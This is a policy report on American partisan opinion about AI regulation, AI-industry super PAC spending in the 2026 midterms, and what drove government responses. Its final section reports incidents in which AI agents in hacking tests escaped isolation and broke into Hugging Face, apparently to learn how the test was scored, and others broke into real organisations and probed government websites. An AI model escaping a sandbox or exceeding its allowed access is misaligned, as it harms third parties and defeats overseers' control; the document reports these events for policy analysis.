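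Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. This 65-point gap is much larger than the 24-point gap from the same survey, but it reflects a choice between two politicians rather than support for a policy, and most supporters of a party prefer their own candidate on nearly everything. It is more fairly compared with the gaps on the other issues for which Annenberg asked about Harris and Trump. AI had the smallest gap of the eight issues, while the gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In both parties, 22% thought the two politicians would have done about equally well on AI, compared with 6 or 7% on immigration.

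Other polls confirm that neither party has a firm advantage on AI. In April 2026, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026). Nearly everyone in that poll chose a party, but many people reject both when pollsters make it easy to do so. In the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 26% trusted Democrats more, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. An NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March found that 33% of voters considered both parties inadequate on AI, and a further 24% saw little difference between them. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of the people who identify with a party thought it was better equipped than its rival to handle AI.

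Republicans are also divided over Trump's handling of AI. In an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of it. Among other Republicans, who make up about four in ten of the party, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved. The gap between the two Republican groups suggests that Trump's position alone doesn't determine Republican voters' views on AI.

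### Republicans have warmed to AI companies

Democratic and Republican voters' views have diverged faster on AI companies than on AI rules. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X shifted in the same direction. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Anthropic, which was in the ranking for the first time, had a gap of one point.

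The newspaper's figures don't support its conclusion that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of such companies. In the same survey, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. A gap in scores also doesn't show which party's views changed. TikTok and X are primarily social media platforms, so their scores may reflect opinions of their owners more than opinions of AI.

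The administration had given Republicans a reason to dislike Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Trump and the defence secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The order may have lowered Anthropic's score among Republicans, which might otherwise have been higher, as it was for the rest of the industry. Or most people may not have heard of the dispute. There is no way to tell without a score from before the order.

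Republicans like AI companies more than Democrats do, but in the Demand Progress poll only 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety adequate priority. In the same poll, 74% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Demand Progress wants stricter rules, and its questions may have encouraged these answers. Still, the low trust is consistent with other pollsters' findings that most Republicans support regulation.

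### Local officials moved closer together

Surveys of politicians are rarer than surveys of voters. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials from counties, towns and cities whether the government should regulate AI. They surveyed 524 officials in 2022, in the months before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023, in the months after.

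| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 | 16 |

The gap halved in a year because Republican officials changed their minds, at a time when they were hearing much more about AI. The surveys interviewed different people each time, and the researchers acknowledge that other events could have contributed, but a 25-point rise among Republicans is much too large to be chance. Greater attention to AI evidently doesn't have to widen the gap between the parties.

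Democratic and Republican officials had similar views on most of AI's likely risks and benefits, but they differed more on policy. Democrats were more supportive of nearly every proposal, including rules to make sure that deployed systems are safe, robust and fair. They were also more supportive of higher corporate taxes and a stronger social safety net, which they would probably have favored regardless of AI. A Republican mayor may expect AI to spread misinformation and still doubt that a new federal rule would help. Persuading more Republicans that AI is dangerous might therefore do less for safety policy than finding rules that they think would work.

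The surveys end in mid-2023, before Biden's executive order and well before Trump's fight with the states. They also provide little evidence of what voters think about frontier AI risk specifically, because "safe, robust and fair" covers hiring software as well as models that could help with a biological weapon.

### An experiment with an invented politician

None of these surveys shows what happens when politicians start arguing about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to find out with an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by a made-up politician, or no statement at all:

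- The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, and policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said that the future was uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among those who had read none of the statements, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those shares.

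| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements shifted opinions in the expected direction, but none of them made people more willing to act. The optimistic statement mainly affected people who began as pessimists, and the pessimistic one mainly affected optimists, so the statements didn't harden existing views. Among those still willing to sign, the optimistic and balanced statements pushed people towards the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues count this as a fall in polarisation, and found no significant difference in the results by country or political ideology. They think these results help explain why parties have mostly avoided the subject, since a party looking for issues that divide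 voters gains little from one on which arguments bring them together.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than its results. Of the three statements, the pessimistic one is closest to what a supporter of strict rules might say, and it did not measurably reduce people's stated willingness to act. The other two reduced it slightly. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. When they contacted 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

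The more serious limitation is that the politician was fictional, so participants had no long-standing loyalty or dislike towards them. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a political argument about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to the same argument from Trump or a prominent Democrat. The statements were also about jobs, and people could react differently to a warning about catastrophe.

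Parties may also be holding back because they don't know whom to appeal to. Battiston and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say who will win and lose from AI in the long term. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether politicians can exploit AI for partisan gain depends on who the public believes will win and lose. If so, the parties could start to fight over AI once the losers become obvious, particularly if most of them vote for the same party.

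### How climate change split the parties

A small party gap can grow into a large one, as it did on climate change. Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In the late 1990s, about half of each party said they had. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so, and by 2021 it was about eight in ten Democrats and three in ten Republicans, a gap of around 50 points. Some of the growth came from people changing party rather than changing their minds about the climate, which is another way an issue can become partisan.

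By 1997, climate change had been prominent and politically important for about a decade without dividing voters much by party. The NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee in 1988 that warming was under way. Four years later a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations climate treaty, and the Senate approved it without a roll-call vote.

Political scientists usually explain the later split by elite cues, which are signals from politicians or parties about which side their supporters should take. Few voters have time to study climate models, so following a party they already trust saves effort. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that once an issue is polarised, people tend to adopt the position of their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments.

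In an early example, the Clinton administration campaigned in autumn 1997 for the agreement that became the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to limit their emissions. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that overall opinion barely changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans widened. Afterwards, Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, became the country's best-known climate campaigner, while many leading Republicans and organisations that received money from fossil fuel companies disputed the science.

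Democrats may also have helped to divide voters on climate change without meaning to. In *Party Cues in the News*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued that news reports on the issue contained more cues from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters became more sceptical in response. If they are right, voters can learn which side to take from the party they dislike as well as from their own. Republican voters could then turn against AI safety because Democrats had made it their cause, even if few Republican leaders attacked it.

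### Is AI on the same course?

AI has been a major public issue for only four years, which is weak evidence that voters won't divide over it by party, since climate change had no large party gap nine years after Hansen's testimony. Voters' feelings about AI may already be more divided than their views on climate were at that stage. The 16-point gap on extinction risk is wider than the gap Gallup found on global warming in the late 1990s, though the questions are very different. Voters have also begun to hear the kind of political cue that mattered for climate. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and he used the same word about climate change for years.

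However, American voters are far more divided in general than they were in the 1990s. A 16-point gap would have stood out on many issues then, but it is modest today. Annenberg found AI the least divisive of the eight subjects on which it compared Harris and Trump.

The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who think the government is doing too little about AI also seems to have stayed roughly constant as AI became more important to people. Navigator found that 7% of Americans placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Over much the same period, the gap went from 24 points in Annenberg's survey to 26 in the ABC/Post/Ipsos one. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the polls came from different organisations and the differences between them could hide a change of several points.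 But if the parties automatically split as an issue became more important to people, a threefold increase in ten months would probably have widened the gap more visibly.

The most important difference from climate change is that Republicans' support for action on AI shows no sign of falling. The share of Republicans who believed the effects of global warming had begun fell substantially as that issue became partisan. Republicans have become less worried about AI since 2023, but 54% of them supported strict regulation in April 2025, and 61% supported stricter regulation in October 2026. The wording of the two questions differed, so the increase may not be real.

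Democrats and Republicans therefore seem to be starting to divide over AI and the companies that build it, as they once did over climate change, but they are not dividing over regulation in the same way. That could change later, because a Republican who admires OpenAI and worries less about AI each year may eventually stop seeing why it needs regulating. But it might not, since many people value banks and drug companies and still want the government to supervise them.

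The share of Republicans who want regulation is a better warning sign of a partisan split than the gap between the parties. The gap can grow because more Democrats want regulation, even if Republican voters' support for a safety bill doesn't fall. All the polls in the table predate the November 2026 elections, after which Democrats will decide which AI bills come to a vote in Congress. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, the Republican share is most likely to fall when the best-known AI safety bill has only Democratic sponsors.

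## Where do politicians and campaign donors stand, and what did the 2026 midterms show?

Both parties are divided on AI. President Trump wants American companies to build quickly under light national rules, but some of his best-known supporters want to rein those companies in. Some Democrats want to ban superintelligence, while others worry more about keeping American companies competitive.

| Group | Examples | Main aims | Concern about frontier AI risk |
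|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: Trump and technology investors | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen | Growth, a lead over China, one light national rule | Low, at least until the incidents of 2026 |
| Republicans: populists | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene | Protect workers, children and the powers of states | High for Hawley and Bannon |
| Republicans: family and religious groups | Institute for Family Studies | Protect children and family life | Mixed |
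| Democrats: the Sanders wing | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Protect jobs, curb billionaires, ban superintelligence | High, among many other complaints |
| Democrats: authors of frontier rules | Scott Wiener, Alex Bores, Lori Trahan | Testing, audits and incident reports | High |
| Democrats: closer to the industry | Jimmy Panetta, Ben McAdams | National rules that leave room for innovation | Unclear |

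### Republicans disagree about whom AI serves

The Republican split was already open in November 2025, when *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described it. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was warning that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI companies, had argued more sweepingly in two 2023 essays that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that the fear of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error". If he is right, safety rules for frontier models do real harm and have hardly any benefits.

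The populists are concerned first with the people who might lose out from AI. Hawley told a conservative conference in September 2025 that AI threatened working people's jobs and liberty, and later that month he co-sponsored the Senate bill to require testing of advanced models. Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement that October calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, objected mainly to the federal government overriding the states, which she said "must retain the right to regulate". A politician who shares only Greene's concern could vote against a strong federal safety law if it replaced state laws.

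Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's main AI adviser represented companies "whose interests are fundamentally misaligned with the base". He wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners. These groups talk mostly about chatbots, children and jobs, but in May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases and opposing efforts to build machines smarter than humans that nobody can control.

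### Democrats agree on the villain more than the policy

Most Democrats find it easy to attack the AI industry. Weigel compared their campaign against dangerous chatbots to the fight against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and Senator Chris Murphy told him that "the AI industry controls this White House". In the November 2025 elections, Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, though many of those limits were about who pays for data centres' electricity.

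Sanders combines these economic complaints with a fear of catastrophe. He has repeatedly warned of mass job losses, and in December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. The bill to ban superintelligence that he and Casar introduced in 2026 deals directly with loss of control. After the midterms Casar said the new majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which covers frontier risk as one concern among several.

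Democrats closer to the industry also say they want rules. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, Panetta, from California, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". McAdams, from Utah, said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails. In these remarks, neither said much about which dangers a law should address.

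### Two networks, each with an arm for both parties

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
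| Aim | One light national framework that overrides state laws | Stricter oversight, with states free to regulate |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Reported spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

Leading the Future began in August 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that the group created its two arms to have allies in Congress whichever party was in power. Public First formed in response. Two former members of Congress lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function".

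Fundraising totals for each network depend on the date and on whether they include pledges. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised just over $50 million by the end of 2025. By April the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the total for Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the other network, at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to a headline in the AI policy publication Transformer, Anthropic's donations could not be used to influence elections, so the company may have helped the campaigns only indirectly, by paying for other work.

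Separate arms let each network tailor its advertisements to each party's voters. American Mission's advertisements for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Think Big's advertisements against Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency. A co-founder of Palantir is one of Leading the Future's donors. Neither message was about AI policy, so either could persuade a voter who had no view on whether federal law should override state law.

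The money can also be hard to follow. A campaign finance watchdog complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that American Mission and Think Big had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. Public First Action is a nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors the way a super PAC does.

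Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The two groups share some donors and a strategist. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, including $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Such spending is also meant to frighten politicians who are not in the race. Doug Calidas, who lobbies for AI safety rules, said members of both parties were scared that AI companies would do the same.

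### Alex Bores loses in Manhattan

Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. His platform included independent safety testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, and he was the only candidate it opposed before the primary on 23 June 2026. He lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted.

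Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main sums that outside groups and donors spent on the race:

| Source | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
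| Dream NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

The AI industry's opponents spent more than twice as much as the industry and still lost. But Lasher had been the favourite from the start. Jerrold Nadler, who was giving up the seat, and Governor Kathy Hochul both endorsed him, and Bloomberg alone spent more on his side than Leading the Future did. Any of these advantages could explain his four-point margin.

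The attack may even have helped Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. Bores was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, but in May the gap was four points or less, and he led in some polls. The attention he got as the industry's enemy may have caused part of this rise. The pro-safety money, much of which arrived late, may also have helped, as may voters getting to know him. All three happened in the same few months, so nobody can separate their effects.

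Manhattan Democrats also were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. Lasher wanted a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race. Transformer's conclusion that AI safety was not yet a winning issue seems right, but the race can't show much more than that because only one candidate made the issue central.

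The win cost Leading the Future funding. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's support for the group, and he dropped a planned $25 million donation. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### Ten of 17, and 41 of 48

In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's total may still rise, because two races were too close to call when Bloomberg published its count.

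These are success rates of 59% and 85%, but they mostly reflect which candidates each network chose. Suppose a donor backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and eight underdogs with a 25% chance each. The donor should expect about 41 winners even if the money changes no votes. Leading the Future favoured safe seats. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes it backing candidates in reliably Republican districts, where the primary normally decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch.

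Public First also backed some candidates who were already likely to win, and it spent about a quarter of its money on Bores. Both networks mostly stayed out of general elections, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Primary wins would therefore be a better test of the networks' influence than seats won in November, but a network can also pick the front-runner in a primary.

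Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The losers included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, whose district Fox had counted as reliably Republican in the spring. But Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the network had supported in his primary, held a contested seat.

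Money spent on a safe seat can still help a donor if the winner feels grateful, or at least takes the donor's calls. A group that mainly wants to stop or weaken bills also needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them. But the winner may not support the donor's positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, and he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

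### How much did AI money spend on Darline Graham?

Leading the Future's biggest embarrassment was in South Carolina. The governor had appointed Darline Graham to the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey, and she ran for a full term after Trump told her to, according to NOTUS's *Darline Graham Takes Over Lindsey Graham’s Leadership PAC*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who ran on a broad technology agenda that included more protection for children online.

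Published figures for the AI industry's spending on Graham range from about $1.2 million to $4.8 million. The differences seem to come from the date and from which committees each source counts:

- Citation Needed, a tracker of political money that draws on FEC filings, listed $1,194,965 from American Mission before the election.
- WIRED reported over $2 million from American Mission after the election.
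- NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million for the whole network.
- TechCrunch gives $4.8 million for American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to the network. Miller and colleagues give the same total but describe it as Building the Future's spending through two arms.

Official records do not yet settle how much the committees spent. The FEC's page *GRAHAM, DARLINE* lists no outside spending, but its totals leave out the reports that committees must file within 24 or 48 hours of spending money close to an election. That leaves the $1.2 million as the only figure based on filings. It dates from before the election, so it probably misses much of what the committees spent in the final weeks. The best estimate for both committees together is about $4.8 million. Graham's own campaign had raised about $1.9 million, according to the same FEC page, so AI money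 probably paid for more of her advertising than her campaign did.

### Wiener and Rutinel go to Congress

Two candidates who had written well-known state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent San Francisco, and the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won that state's 8th district.

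Wiener knows more about frontier AI legislation than almost anyone else entering Congress, but San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway. Rutinel's win is better evidence of voters' views on AI, because his district is competitive and he made his work on AI central to his campaign. But Colorado's original AI law mainly addressed discrimination by systems that decide on jobs, loans and similar matters, so his voters were not endorsing rules on catastrophic risk.

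### What the exit polls asked

According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% of voters nationally said AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds figures for three states and compares them with other polls. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
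|---|---|---|
| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? | All voters | 56% yes |
| The same question | Ohio, Texas and Mississippi | 55%, 57% and 53% yes |
| Will AI hurt society? | Ohio, Texas and Mississippi | 58%, 56% and 55% yes |
| What is the most important issue in your vote for Congress? | Voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll | Less than 1% said AI and data centres |
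| How important is each of 11 issues? | Voters in a recent Gallup poll | AI and data centres came 10th |

The 56% is less impressive when compared with voters' answers about other issues. AI came last in several of the NBC exit polls that asked about multiple factors, including the cost of living and corruption. As in Pew's survey before the election, respondents could call as many issues important as they liked. The question also combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about water use and voters worried about runaway models would have given the same answer.

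CNN asked voters in its exit poll for their single top concern. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters — but Democrats aren't popular either* (2026) reports 39% for the economy, 32% for democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for health care, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list and the poll can't show how many people would have picked it, though the Times/Siena figure suggests very few.

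NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it. That looks high, because none of the three states in Cato's figures reached 60%. Exit poll results change as officials count more votes, and Bloomberg may have used an early version. Broadcasters also often share exit poll data, as in 2025, when SSRS polled for CBS News, CNN, NBC and others at once. If they shared data again in 2026, similar numbers from two channels would not be independent confirmation.

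### A mandate for regulation?

Some Democrats took the result as a mandate to act. Casar called it an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to unseat two years earlier, won in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres. Gina Hinojosa campaigned on the same issue in Texas and won the race for governor, although Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans there.

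Some evidence links opposition to data centres with support for Democrats. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed a data centre in their community preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article in Talking Points Memo by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that the link remained after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. It also reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres succeeded, though Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

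The link doesn't show which way the influence ran. A voter who disliked Trump because of prices might have turned against data centres after hearing him praise them. The survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and their answers are more relevant to frontier risk. While 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities, only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

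The other reading is that voters were punishing Trump, and AI was just one of many things his party had defended. Most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by him, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press survey in all 50 states. CNN's exit poll found that 62% disapproved of him, and 44% of voters said their finances were worse than two years earlier. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms even in better conditions.

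CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* contains what may be the best evidence against a mandate. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition did not decide their vote, which is much what polls before the election had suggested.

The second reading explains more of the result. Showing that AI moved many votes would require evidence that Democrats who campaigned on it did better than similar Democrats in similar districts who didn't, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet. AI could still have decided a few close races. Voters gave no sign of demanding audits or tests for biological weapons risks, although they elected several people who support such measures.

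Politicians may act on the first reading whether or not it is correct. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said members of Congress would now be more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending. That seems plausible after Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost, and it would weaken the threat that Leading the Future had tried to create by attacking Bores.

### Does the result make AI more partisan?

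The donors have made it easier for Democrats to treat AI as Trump's cause. According to Miller and colleagues, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, both mainly to the Republican side. Leading the Future has a bipartisan structure, but its funders' support for Republicans is still easy to see. In his concession speech, Bores called them "the very people who are fueling Donald Trump", telling Democratic voters that opposing the AI industry and opposing the president are the same fight.

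Public First supports candidates in both parties, but its Democrats did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost. Nearly all the winners who campaigned against the technology industry were also Democrats, and their party will now control both chambers of Congress. If Democrats make AI safety part of a wider attack on Trump and his donors, Republicans who agree with them about audits will find it harder to say so.

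But the money also divides each party. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to protect Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, from a challenger on her left. In California, Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that opposes the industry, spent over $1 million against the Democratic incumbent Jimmy Gomez, who lost to a candidate the group supported. Anthropic's money will make some of the Sanders wing suspicious of safety rules that a frontier company helped promote, while Think Big has given other Democrats a reason to stay friendly with the industry.

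Republicans could also conclude that close ties to AI companies lose elections. Many of their candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre building before the vote. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said afterwards that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Donalds, who favours state rules, will be a Republican governor.

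On balance, the midterms probably did more to tie the AI industry to one party than to make AI regulation a partisan issue. Voters can now easily see which party most of the best-known AI donors prefer, but Republicans as a party have not rejected safety testing. Hawley, Maloy and the evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump would all have to change their minds or lose influence before they could.

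## What caused the response: new capabilities, incidents, advocacy or other worries?

Wiener, Hawley and Sanders all want binding rules for frontier developers, but Wiener worked on catastrophic risk from the start, while Hawley and Sanders talk at least as much about jobs and the power of large companies. Governments also had several reasons to act. Four explanations for their response are common, and each predicts different timing and different measures.

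| Explanation | When governments should act | What their measures should address |
|---|---|---|
| Visible new capabilities | Soon after a model impresses or alarms many people | Whatever that model can do |
| Incidents | After AI systems cause real trouble, and rarely before | The kind of failure that just happened |
| Advocacy and warnings from the industry | After campaigns, where advocates have access to officials | Pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control |
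| Jobs, children, electricity prices and data centres | As people notice these effects in their own lives | Chatbots, layoffs, electricity bills and buildings |

### ChatGPT and the attention it attracted

The analysis that timed official responses to six AI milestones also looked at what drove those responses. It compared news coverage and Google search data with a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. The coverage, a decade of articles on AI and nuclear energy, came from GDELT, a global news database. Regulatory events on AI rose nearly sevenfold after ChatGPT, from 0.15 a month to one a month. Coverage of AI was unusually positive over the same period, which counts against the idea that alarming news stories drive regulation.

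The analysis also suggests that journalists followed the public. Search interest predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). Adding the volume of coverage to a model that already included searches did not improve the prediction of regulation.

This is weak evidence of cause. The statistical tests could not establish whether public attention leads to regulation or whether laws, news and capabilities were all simply rising at once. ChatGPT's release was a single event, and lobbying and campaigning also grew after it. Some of the later regulatory events, such as the EU's AI Act, came from work that began before the release. The list also includes regulation of any kind, counting a rule on deepfakes the same as a requirement to test whether a model could help someone make biological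 weapons, so the sevenfold rise does little to explain why some of the rules were about safety.

Comparing ChatGPT with other advances is more informative. The author found no direct regulatory response to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, or to AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaFold 2 still had no binding rules of its own after five years. Technical progress alone evidently wasn't enough to prompt regulation. ChatGPT was different because anyone, including legislators, could try it.

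The Trump administration's change of course is a second case. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, said on ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI policy because banks, frightened by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, contacted the Treasury. Leicht thought officials who had ignored AI's progress were likely to overreact once they noticed it, because they had built up no expertise.

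Leicht thinks the resulting arrangements between the government and the companies are too focused on cyberattacks. They give defenders early access to a model so they can repair their software before others get the model. The same approach would not work for a model that was very good at designing pathogens, because nobody could stockpile vaccines against all of them in advance. If he is right, a capability determined both the timing and the content of the policy, as the first explanation predicts. His account is one analyst's reading and relies partly on press reports. But the best-known incident cannot have prompted Trump's order on a voluntary framework for frontier models, because he signed it in June 2026, a month before the incident.

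### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

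The main official reactions came over the next few months.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did |
|---|---|
| August | Members of Congress asked why the federal testing centre had stopped publishing |
| Early September | Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 25 September | The United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord |
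| 30 September | An FTC official confirmed an investigation of several AI companies |
| 4 October | Trump chose the head of a task force that has 120 days to report |

No government is known to have fined a company over the break-ins, ordered one to stop training or passed a law that makes companies report such events. OpenAI itself decided to pause some of its training in August and again in September. California's reporting requirement may not cover break-ins that hurt nobody, and the federal task force will only consider whether a federal requirement is needed.

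Some of the reactions might have happened without the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The accord came 11 weeks after the breach but only 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, so it is hard to know which influenced it more.

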